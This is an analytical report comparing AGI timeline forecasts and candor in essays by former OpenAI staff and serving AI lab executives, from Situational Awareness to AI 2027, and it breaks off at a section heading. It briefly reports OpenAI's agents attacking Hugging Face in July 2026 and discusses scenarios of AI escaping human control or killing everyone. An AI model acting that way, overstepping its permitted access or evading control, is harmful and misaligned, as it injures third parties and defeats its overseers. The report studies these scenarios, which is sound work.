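# AGI forecasts by former AI lab staff and by serving lab executives, compared

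## The authors, the texts and how they can be compared

Since 2024, a few people with experience inside frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable AI systems, have published long forecasts of what AI will do and when. Some had left their company before publishing, and the others are serving executives. All of them expect AI to surpass people at a great deal of intellectual work within years rather than decades. They differ over the dates, the dangers they emphasize and what they want from governments. Employment may partly explain these differences, since a chief executive has to consider customers, staff and investors and a former employee does not. But this is hard to test, because the authors also wrote at different times, for different readers and often about different events.

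### The authors

All five of the main authors have worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

Leopold Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, which The New Atlantis relays in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. Two months later he published the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). By then he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had a financial stake in the subject but no employer to protect. He states in the series that everything in it comes from public information, his own ideas, general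 knowledge of the field or San Francisco gossip. He is an insider in the sense that he knows the people involved and their assumptions.

Daniel Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI, where he wrote internal reports on how the race to build human-level AI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, a reprint of a New York Times column. He now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. The nonprofit's *About Us* describes his three co-authors: Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the top of a RAND leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, a safety researcher who founded an advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard master's student specialising in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it readable. Calling "AI 2027"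 a former insider's forecast is shorthand, since only one of its four authors is a former insider.

Dario Amodei began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He became vice president of research at OpenAI and left in 2021 to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*. He is Anthropic's chief executive. His other texts are *Machines of Loving Grace*, *The Adolescence of Technology*, *Policy on the AI Exponential* and the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

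Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and is its chief executive. He wrote "The Intelligence Age" in September 2024 and *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. Jakub Pachocki wrote *An Alien Mind* (2026). He came to OpenAI in 2017 from theoretical computer science and competitive programming and has been its chief scientist since 2024, according to Lifeboat's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is included only for a joint statement he and Altman issued on 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei's latest essay, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

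This report labels texts rather than people. A text counts as a former insider's if the writer had worked at a frontier AI company and wrote it after leaving. It counts as a serving executive's if the writer held a senior post at such a company when it appeared. Where both descriptions fit, the text is labelled as a serving executive's. This applies to Amodei, who used to work at OpenAI but published everything in this period as head of a competitor.

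### Twelve texts

The AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Tremlett (2026), in a discussion thread on the scenario, lists six named authors: the four from "AI 2027" plus Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt.

| Date | Text | Author | Status at publication | Length and genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner | Former insider (OpenAI); investor | 165 pages; essay series |
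| September 2024 | *The Intelligence Age* | Altman | Serving executive (OpenAI) | Short essay |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei | Serving executive (Anthropic) | 14,000 words; essay on benefits |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | One former insider (OpenAI) among four authors | Long website; dated scenario |
| 10 June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Altman | Serving executive (OpenAI) | Short post on a personal blog |
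| 26 January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei | Serving executive (Anthropic) | 20,000 words; essay on risks |
| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Amodei | Serving executive (Anthropic) | About 6,000 words; policy essay |
| 9 July 2026 | *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | Kokotajlo and five co-authors | 90 pages; scenario as recommendation |
| 6 September 2026 | *An Alien Mind* | Pachocki | Serving executive (OpenAI) | About 3,000 words; essay on the company's site |
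| 12 September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei | Serving executive (Anthropic) | 3,800 words; proposal |
| 30 November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Amodei | Serving executive (Anthropic, on Nasdaq since 19 November) | Essay with principles for legislation |
| 30 November 2026 | Joint statement | Altman and Brockman | Serving executives (OpenAI) | Company leaders' statement |

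Serving executives wrote nine of the twelve texts, and Amodei wrote five of those nine. A claim about what executives think can therefore easily turn out to be about what Amodei thinks.

The texts also differ in length. Aschenbrenner's 165 pages contain about 50,000 words by Axios' count, and Amodei's January essay has 20,000 according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Altman's 2025 post is short. Longer texts have more room for probabilities, caveats and admissions, so their absence from a blog post is weaker evidence of reticence than their absence from a book-length text.

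### What the dates refer to

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but the boundary is vague and authors draw it in different places. Amodei avoids the term, calling it imprecise and overhyped, and writes instead of "powerful AI". He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer like a remote worker and to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots. It runs in millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. This is a higher bar than AGI in the usual sense, so anyone forecasting both should expect powerful AI no earlier than AGI.

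Superintelligence is a still higher level of capability, which SmarterX describes in *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* as AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

Two further terms describe how AI might get from one level to the next. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does further research. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in capability caused by this process. An author can expect recursive self-improvement but doubt the explosion, for instance because running experiments and building chip factories takes time however capable the AI researcher is.

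Kokotajlo uses finer-grained milestones. He drew four on a whiteboard for The Star's columnist, in this order: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher that can direct teams of such coders, a superintelligent AI researcher, and artificial superintelligence in general. His group's later forecasts use a related milestone, the automated coder, meaning AI that can fully take over the coding in AI research. A date for the first milestone is little guide to when AGI will arrive unless the reader also knows how fast the forecaster expects AI to advance from there.

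Altman's language is the hardest to tie to a date. His 2025 title uses the word "singularity", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise in a 2005 book that predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Altman opens by saying that humanity is past the "event horizon". Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, takes this to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which can't be converted into a year for AGI.

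Even when two authors date the same milestone, they may be reporting different statistics. The modal year is the single most likely year. The median year is the one by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance. Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2026, spreads her belief about the arrival of AGI like this:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
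| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 9% | 60% |
| 2031 | 7% | 67% |
| 2032 | 6% | 73% |
| 2033–2040 | 15% | 88% |
| Later or never | 12% | 100% |

Her mode is 2027, to which she gives 18%, more than any other year. Her median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is skewed towards late dates, since AGI cannot arrive before the present but could arrive very late. She could truthfully write that AGI might come as early as 2026, that 2027 is the most likely year, or that AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2029. Three people with her forecast could each make one of these statements and seem to disagree. She could also write a scenario set in 2027, because a story needs one date for each event, while thinking there is a 74% chance that AGI will come later or not at all.

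### Why a raw comparison misleads

Parekh (2026), in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays*, put fourteen prominent voices into one matrix, with columns for the risk each names, the remedy, the timeline and who decides. The matrix works well enough for his purpose, which was to contrast American and Chinese attitudes. But his summary of the American timelines combines forecasts of three different events, written up to two years apart: powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, superintelligence this decade and an automated researcher by March 2028. Readers therefore can't tell from that column whether people who leave the companies expect AGI sooner than people who stay.

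The gap in time is probably the worst problem for comparing these texts. In April 2025 The Star's columnist could still write that AI tools could barely order a burrito without getting stuck. Seventeen months later Pachocki described systems that operate computers, work with one another and carry out research projects. A forecaster whose temperament and job had stayed the same would have written quite different things at those two dates. Amodei comes close to being an example. In his September 2026 essay he says that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, and he now argues for it. He ran Anthropic throughout, so a change of job cannot explain the shift.

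Differences in genre can also make comparisons misleading. The AI Futures Project offers its newer scenario as a recommendation, so the 2040 in the title does not mean that Kokotajlo's group moved its forecast from 2027 to 2040. In that scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. In his 2024 essay, Amodei set out to sketch the world "if everything goes right", and in January 2026 he turned to mapping the risks. Comparing the 2024 essay with "AI 2027" would therefore mostly show what each author chose to write about, rather than how worried each was.

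The texts also differ in their intended readers. Amodei wrote his June 2026 essay largely in terms of American policy and released it alongside a legislative proposal. Altman's 2025 post appeared on his personal blog. "AI 2027" invited readers to challenge it, offering $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing its authors' minds on an important forecast. An offer like that gives a writer a reason to be specific that a chief executive addressing legislators doesn't have.

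The simplest partial remedy is to compare texts from the same period. Aschenbrenner's series can be compared with the two executives' essays of autumn 2024, and "AI 2027" with "The Gentle Singularity", which followed it by about two months. Amodei's essays from the first half of 2026 can be compared with the revisions that the "AI 2027" authors were then making to their own dates, and "AI 2040" with the executives' calls later that year for a slowdown. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) offers a closer match than any of these. It compares Amodei's September essay with the statements of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that same week, and finds the same diagnosis in both and one disagreement, over whether Anthropic should slow down on its own. This contrast is more informative than most because the company and the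 week are the same, but it is a single pair, and Coxon was explaining a resignation, not publishing a forecast.

Pairing texts by date does not account for differences in genre and audience, and the dates match only roughly. "AI 2040" came out on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei names that attack as one of two things that persuaded him to call for slower progress, but "AI 2040" was published too early to cover it. Pairing also does not correct for who chooses to leave, or for the non-disparagement agreements that departing staff often sign, promising not to criticise the company.

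### Four checks for candor

Dates and policies are fairly easy to compare once the terms are straight. Candor is harder, because readers tend to find frankness in whoever agrees with them. Four questions, put to every text in the same way, reduce the room for that:

1. Does the author give dates or probabilities?
2. Does the author state the worst outcome that he or she expects?
3. Does the author report failures of his or her own company or camp?
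4. Does the author tell the reader what the text leaves out?

Only the text itself counts, so "AI 2027" gets no credit for the 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity that Kokotajlo gave in an interview with The Star's columnist. A text gets credit on the third question only if it reports something that went wrong. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies are themselves a tier of risk, and that this was "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say, as Axios quoted him in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He was franker than most people in his position, but he was describing a danger, not reporting a failure.

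In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes of powerful AI: "I think it could come as early as 2026". He adds that it could also take much longer. On the first question, this forecast gets half marks because it names a year, which is more than many executives offer, but gives no probability or latest date. Almost nothing that could happen after 2025 would count against him, since the forecast allows for powerful AI arriving in 2026 or in 2045. "A 20% chance by the end of 2026" would have earned full marks, because readers could compare it with his other forecasts and score them.

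Aschenbrenner had no employer when he wrote his best-known line, that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", but it too gives a year without a probability. We also can't tell from the check why an author left the probability out, because honest uncertainty and a lawyer's edit could lead to the same sentence.

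## 2024: "Situational Awareness" beside "Machines of Loving Grace" and "The Intelligence Age"

The first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, opens with Aschenbrenner's line about 2027, and most of the chapter is arithmetic supporting it. He estimates how much more computing, broadly defined, went into each generation of OpenAI's language models, projects that growth four years ahead, and asks what the next generation should be able to do. Altman and Amodei, who both published that autumn, offer no comparable calculation. Altman bases his forecast on the claim that AI gets better with scale, and Amodei sets timing aside to ask what happens after powerful AI arrives.

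### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner counts growth in "effective compute", which combines raw computation with algorithmic efficiency, in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If a company trains a new model with 100 times as much raw computation as the last one (two orders of magnitude), and its algorithms have meanwhile become 100 times more efficient (two more), its effective compute has grown 10,000-fold (four). He uses these units because language models have so far improved fairly predictably as effective compute grew.

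He starts with the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2, released in 2019, could string together a few plausible sentences, and he likens it to a preschooler. GPT-4, released in 2023, did well on most high-school and college aptitude tests, so he likens it to a smart high-school student. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, imply that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times more raw computation to train GPT-4 than GPT-2 (3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude). He credits better algorithms with another one or two orders of magnitude. The companies don't publish their efficiency figures, so he infers this partly from prices. At launch, GPT-4 cost about as much to use as GPT-3 had, although it was far more capable.

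He expects somewhat less from hardware over the next four years. He thinks a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, which would add two orders of magnitude, is very likely by the end of 2027. A cluster costing over $100 billion would add about three, which he calls plausible. For algorithms, he extends a past trend. Between 2012 and 2021, the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, fell by about half an order of magnitude a year, and Epoch AI found a similar though less certain rate for language models. Four more years at that rate would add two orders of magnitude.

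| Orders of magnitude from | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | Long-run trend over four years | Aschenbrenner's forecast, 2023–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computation | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| Growth in effective compute | 30,000 to 1 million times | 10,000 times | 1,000 to 1 million times, best guess 100,000 |

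Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude is a little generous by his own figures. The trends alone give four, which is less than the last jump, and the middle of his hardware range plus his best guess for algorithms gives 4.5. Reaching five would take either the $100 billion cluster or unusually good luck with algorithms. But this doesn't weaken the forecast much, because at one order of magnitude a year, a shortfall of one would delay the same total only from 2027 to 2028.

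The step from effective compute to ability is much less certain. Aschenbrenner reasons that if one jump of this size took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student, another could take them to the level of an expert who outperforms people with doctorates. He admits that the comparison with human ages is "highly imperfect". The extrapolation also rests on a single earlier jump, and the calculation doesn't establish how much effective compute an AI researcher's job requires. Two months after the series came out, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The assumed link between effective compute and ability probably needs the most.

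Aschenbrenner leaves a further source of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", out of the sum because it is hard to express in the same units. Unhobbling lets a trained model use abilities that it can't use without help. For example, letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it much better at mathematics. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the base version of GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of tasks that required it to act on its own. The released version, which had further training, completed 20%, and still better training, tools and supporting software brought the figure to nearly 40%.

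In 2024, models still couldn't use a computer as a person does or keep working on a project for days. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought. Extending that to several months might be worth another three orders of magnitude of training computation, by a very rough conversion he borrows from experiments with the board game Hex. That gain would far exceed the shortfall in the table. By September 2026 Pachocki was describing systems that operate computers and carry out research projects, so Aschenbrenner seems to have been right at least about the direction.

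Aschenbrenner defines AGI fairly strictly, as AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and in practice almost any job that a person can do remotely. The main obstacle he sees is a shortage of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public copy of the internet contains about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates, and a model that has gone over the same text 16 times learns almost nothing from further repetition. He sees "a very real chance" that this shortage stalls progress, but he expects the companies to find a way around it, partly because they have overcome every previous obstacle and partly because insiders are confident. The insider he quotes is Amodei, who had guessed on a podcast that data would not block progress, so the two men's forecasts of short timelines are not independent.

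In an addendum, Aschenbrenner explains why he gave up his earlier skepticism that AGI could arrive soon. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI will take, but he expects the industry to increase it by about ten orders of magnitude this decade. He expects growth to slow greatly after that, since a trillion-dollar cluster is close to the most anyone could afford. He therefore sees a good chance of reaching the required amount by the early 2030s, but thinks AGI could be a long way off if that doesn't happen. He concludes that the modal year should fall late in this decade and that people can reasonably disagree about the median. This is more cautious than his flat statement, in the same chapter, that "we are on course for AGI by 2027".

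### From automated research to a government project

The second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, argues that AGI would soon lead to an intelligence explosion. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a condensed version of the series, explains that this only requires AI that can do AI research. After a few more years of growth in computing power, the companies could run as many as 100 million AI researchers, possibly at more than human speed. These might make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude, in a year or less. Aschenbrenner expects the same gain from hardware and algorithms combined between 2023 and 2027. If AGI arrived in 2027, AI far beyond human ability could follow in 2028.

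The head count makes the claim sound more extreme than it is. If, say, 100,000 people now work on AI algorithms, Aschenbrenner is assuming that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast, which allows for a lot of duplicated and wasted effort. The bigger uncertainty is whether a shortage of chips would hold these researchers back, because they would have to train models to test their ideas for better algorithms, and all 100 million would be competing for the same machines.

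Aschenbrenner fears that a rapid intelligence explosion might leave researchers too little time to learn how to reliably control AI much smarter than people. He thinks this problem is unsolved but solvable, and writes that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He also expects superintelligence to give whichever country has it a decisive economic and military advantage, which is why he cares so much about theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he complains that the companies compare their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than defense projects, and that they can barely keep out amateur hackers, let alone the Chinese Ministry of State Security. Although the models worth stealing don't exist yet, he argues that the companies are already working out the methods that will produce them, which spies could copy before AGI arrives.

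He expects the remedy to come from the United States government, which he forecasts will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because "no startup can handle superintelligence". *Summary of Situational Awareness*, by another reader of the series, describes this as nationalization, meant to stop secrets from leaking and to prevent private actors from becoming the most powerful players in the world. It adds that much of the work on regulating AI companies misses the point if those companies are about to lose control of the technology to the government.

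Aschenbrenner presents the government project as a prediction, but his reason for expecting it is also a reason for wanting it, so it is fair to count it as a policy recommendation. As an investor in AGI, he gains if readers believe his forecast that trillions of dollars will go into chips, data centers and power stations, but a government takeover might leave private shareholders with very little.

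### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

Amodei starts roughly where Aschenbrenner's second chapter does, with AI that is better than leading experts. He supposes that such powerful AI exists, describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks how much faster science would go. He thinks it could not solve everything within days, because hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run. He also rejects the view that real-world data and social institutions would slow progress so much that AI would change little. He can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress.

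To find a point between these extremes he borrows the idea of marginal returns, which economists use for the extra output that comes from adding more of one input. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. Amodei names five things that might:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster because a cleverer scientist is watching them.
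- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormously powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Laws, habits and ethical limits slow things down. He thinks that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked.
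- The laws of physics allow no exceptions.

Over time, AI could find ways around most of these, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what scientists now have to learn from live animals. So he expects progress to start slowly and then speed up, but never become instant.

In biology, he guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, which would produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten years. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year of the kind that opens up new work, such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines, and that these account for more than half of all progress. He gives several reasons to think that more intelligence would produce more of them. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than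 they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria contain CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes in general. Successful projects often began as neglected sidelines, so a lack of money probably didn't hold them up. Most projects also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

These are reasons to think that intelligence helps, but they don't show a tenfold effect. The first may also have another explanation, since scientists who make one big discovery get better laboratories and more funding, which makes a second easier. Amodei, a former biologist, calls the tenfold figure a guess, which seems right.

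He is clearer about why he doesn't predict a hundredfold speedup. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very skeptical of 100 years in one, although both would require progress at least a hundred times faster. The difference is that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a treatment takes four six-month experiments, each designed from the results of the one before, no number of geniuses could finish it in less than two years, though they could work on a thousand such treatments at the same time. Those sequences could finish within ten years but not within one.

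Amodei thinks clinical trials, another possible obstacle, are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds only a few months of life, researchers need a very large trial to detect the benefit, whereas regulators approved the highly effective COVID vaccines in nine months. He allows about a year per drug from start to finish, which leaves time for several rounds of improvement in the period his forecast covers.

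By the end of that period, Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. He thinks this could happen between 2031 and 2036, 7 to 12 years after he wrote, if AI develops quickly. Those dates are consistent with powerful AI arriving in 2026. He warns that he used no rigorous method to make the list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

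Amodei is less confident outside medicine. He calls 20% annual economic growth in poor countries a "dream scenario" to aim for. He sees no strong reason to think AI favors democracy or peace in the way it favors health, since it could improve propaganda and surveillance as easily as medicine.

### Why Amodei wrote about benefits

Amodei opens by explaining why he seldom writes about AI's benefits. He argues that market forces will deliver many of them whatever anyone says, while people's choices can greatly change the risks, so effort spent on risks goes further. He also thinks that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI, and that spending too much time "talking your book", a finance phrase for promoting one's own investments, is bad for the soul. He dislikes how some AI leaders talk about the future, like prophets leading their people to salvation, and worries that talk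 of uploaded minds and space exploration makes ordinary readers take the subject less seriously.

He wrote the essay anyway, partly because people had concluded from his warnings that he was a pessimist or "doomer". He says he concentrates on risks because they are the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity. He also thinks fear is not enough to motivate people, who need some idea of the goal before they will put aside their quarrels and deal with the dangers. He goes into so much detail because he believes a concrete vision advances discussion more than a heavily hedged one.

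A chief executive has a commercial interest in making his company's technology sound inspiring, so readers needn't take these reasons entirely at face value. But Amodei's worry about propaganda complicates the usual assumption about employment. If the public discounts praise from AI companies, an executive may gain credibility by talking about dangers, so his warnings, including those Amodei published in 2026, don't necessarily run against his interest.

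### Is his forecast too tame?

Readers of Aschenbrenner may find Amodei's future too slow and too orderly. If AI can do AI research, much more capable systems might arrive within a year or two, so it seems odd to focus on what Nobel-level AI does for medicine over a decade. It also seems odd to expect society to stay calm enough to run clinical trials while AI takes over most paid work. Amodei expected this complaint. In a footnote, he predicts that a minority of readers will call his vision "pretty tame" and tells them to "touch grass", internet slang for spending more time in the real world.

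In another footnote, Amodei says that powerful AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns once experiments, data and institutions are the bottleneck. This argument works well for medicine but is weaker for AI research. Experiments there run on computers, with no cells to grow or patients to recruit, so his biological delays don't apply, although chips still limit how many experiments researchers can run. He more or less concedes this, since he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly and places the limits on what it can do in other fields.

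The two forecasts are closer than their tone suggests. Aschenbrenner expects ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less, and Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10, so both predict a speed-up of about ten times. Someone could consistently believe both and expect superintelligence by 2028 but no cure for most cancers until the 2030s. They disagree mainly about how much superintelligence could do in the meantime. Aschenbrenner thinks a year might be long enough for AI to escape human control or for one country to gain a decisive military lead, in which case the pace of medical research would hardly matter. One could use Amodei's framework to argue that weapons also take time to build and test, but he works it out in detail only for biology.

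His answer about disruption is less convincing. He writes that tame is good because people can handle only so much change at once, and that the pace he describes is probably close to that limit. But people's difficulty coping with faster change doesn't make it less likely. He is franker about work. He expects most people to keep their jobs for some time, because when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable. In the long run, he thinks the current economic setup "will no longer make sense", and he doesn't know what should replace it. He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution. He also writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely". So he doesn't deny that the transition could be rough, but the essay is a poor source for estimating how rough because it describes what happens if everything goes right.

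### Altman's few thousand days

Altman (2024) had published *The Intelligence Age* the month before, on 23 September. It sums up the case for AI in fifteen words, saying that deep learning worked, got better with scale, and people put growing resources into it. Aschenbrenner's first chapter has the same premise but puts numbers on it. Altman's forecast is "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He adds that it may take longer but that he is confident we will get there.

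Counted from the day Altman published "The Intelligence Age", 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 3,000 in December 2032. "A few" can also mean more than three, and 5,000 days would extend the forecast to the middle of 2038. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*, took the phrase to mean that AI could surpass people sooner than many expect. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon, defends AI* converted a thousand days into 2.7 years and called this much sooner than the five years that most experts give. But Altman didn't write "a thousand days", and even 2,000 days is about five and a half years. "Perhaps in the early 2030s" would have been much the same forecast, but it would have sounded less imminent.

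The post also doesn't define superintelligence. VentureBeat took a definition, "vastly smarter than humans", from earlier OpenAI statements. Altman presumably expected AGI sooner, but he gives no date for it. He mentions in half a sentence that AI will help make better next-generation systems "at some point further down the road". Aschenbrenner thinks this process could lead to an intelligence explosion within a year.

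Most of the post predicts benefits from AI, including virtual tutors for every child, better healthcare and, eventually, a repaired climate, a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. He grants that it "will not be an entirely positive story" and expects significant change in labor markets, although he thinks most jobs will change more slowly than people expect. The worst outcome he names is a shortage of computing power, which would lead countries to fight wars over AI and make it mostly a tool for the rich. To prevent this, he wants the world to build enough chips and energy supply to make AI cheap.

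Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) pointed out that Altman doesn't try to answer the experts who fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators. Axios also noted that OpenAI was reportedly about to raise around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, which gave him "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI might become. His proposed remedy, cheaper computing power, would also benefit OpenAI, which buys a lot of it. That doesn't make him wrong about scarcity, but we can't tell from the post what he would have written if OpenAI hadn't been raising money.

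Amodei and Altman both ran AI companies, so their jobs can't explain why they approached the same subject differently. Amodei set out limits on what AI could do, field by field, and deliberately avoided discussing space colonies.

### The three texts side by side

| | Aschenbrenner, June | Altman, September | Amodei, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | AGI by 2027 plausible; superintelligence perhaps a year later | Superintelligence possible around 2030 to 2032, or later | Powerful AI possible from 2026, or much later |
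| Main risk | Loss of control; a Chinese lead | Scarce computing power | AI in the hands of authoritarian governments |
| Policy ask | Tight security; a government-led project | More chips and energy | A coalition of democracies that controls the chip supply |
| Dates or probabilities? | Half | Half | Half |
| Worst outcome? | Yes | Half | Half |
| Own side's failures? | Half | No | No |
| Says what it leaves out? | Yes | No | Yes |

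Aschenbrenner, the former lab employee, doesn't give consistently earlier or later dates than the two serving executives. Amodei gives the earliest date, but only as the soonest he thinks possible, whereas Aschenbrenner presents 2027 as where current trends lead. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence a few years sooner than Altman does. None of the three gives a probability, so nobody can say how far apart their views were. Aschenbrenner does show the ranges behind his estimate, so readers can check the inputs over time.

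The three essays differ more on the candor checks. Aschenbrenner states plainly that failure to control superintelligence could be catastrophic. Amodei says the risks could derail everything and calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate", but leaves the details for elsewhere. Altman describes a bad outcome that building more infrastructure would prevent, and readers can't tell whether it is the worst he expects.

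Only Aschenbrenner reports that anything has gone wrong at the AI companies. He gets half marks because he accuses the leading companies as a group and had already lost his job at one of them, so he risked less than a current employee would have. Employment probably matters most on this point, because a chief executive who announced that his company could barely keep out amateur hackers would alarm customers and encourage attacks.

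Aschenbrenner and Amodei both say a good deal about the limits of their arguments. Aschenbrenner (2024) concedes in his introduction that the people whose views he shares may be "an odd footnote in history". Altman, in a much shorter text, says only that many details remain to be figured out.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ in tone but want much the same foreign policy. Aschenbrenner writes that the free world's survival depends on keeping its lead over authoritarian powers, and he names China as the rival. Amodei, who sees a second Cold War coming, proposes an "entente" in which democracies secure their supply chains, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the technology's benefits with countries that support it, until even its opponents found it better to join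 than to compete. Altman's post contains nothing comparable.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of the domestic effort because he thinks no startup can handle superintelligence, while Amodei asks for close cooperation between governments and private AI companies. Either their jobs or their forecasts could explain this difference. Amodei would lose control of Anthropic's most important work in a government takeover. But someone who expects superintelligence within a year of AGI also has more reason to want it under state control than someone who expects the effects to spread over a decade.

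## 2025: "AI 2027" beside "The Gentle Singularity"

Aschenbrenner had argued that AI able to do AI research could lead to superintelligence within about a year, but he didn't describe that year in much detail. The AI Futures Project gave a more detailed account in "AI 2027", published on 3 April 2025. The scenario runs month by month to two alternative endings, in one of which AI kills everyone. On 10 June, Altman published "The Gentle Singularity". As in "AI 2027", AI speeds up AI research and robots build more robots, but people in the 2030s still enjoy ordinary activities such as swimming in lakes.

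### How the authors wrote the scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They started with the period up to mid-2025, then wrote the one after it, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and collected feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and technical research. Separate supplements contain the research behind the story, on timelines, takeoff speed, computing power, security and the goals that AI systems might develop.

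Up to the end of 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For example, the leading company in the story builds data centers that could train a model with 10<sup>28</sup> operations. This is 500 times the paper's estimate for GPT-4, which the paper rounds up to a thousand times. From 2027 the forecast adds the effect of AI doing AI research, which it describes as much harder to predict. It says progress during that year could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in the story. By October 2027 it is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than any human, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Nearly all the dramatic events therefore fall in the part of the forecast that the paper presents as least certain.

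"AI 2027" uses fictional companies. "OpenBrain" is the American leader, three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and "DeepCent" is its Chinese rival. "AI 2027" says OpenBrain was invented to avoid singling out a real company. Using a fictional company also means that Kokotajlo makes no direct prediction about how his former employer would behave.

### From coding agents to automated research

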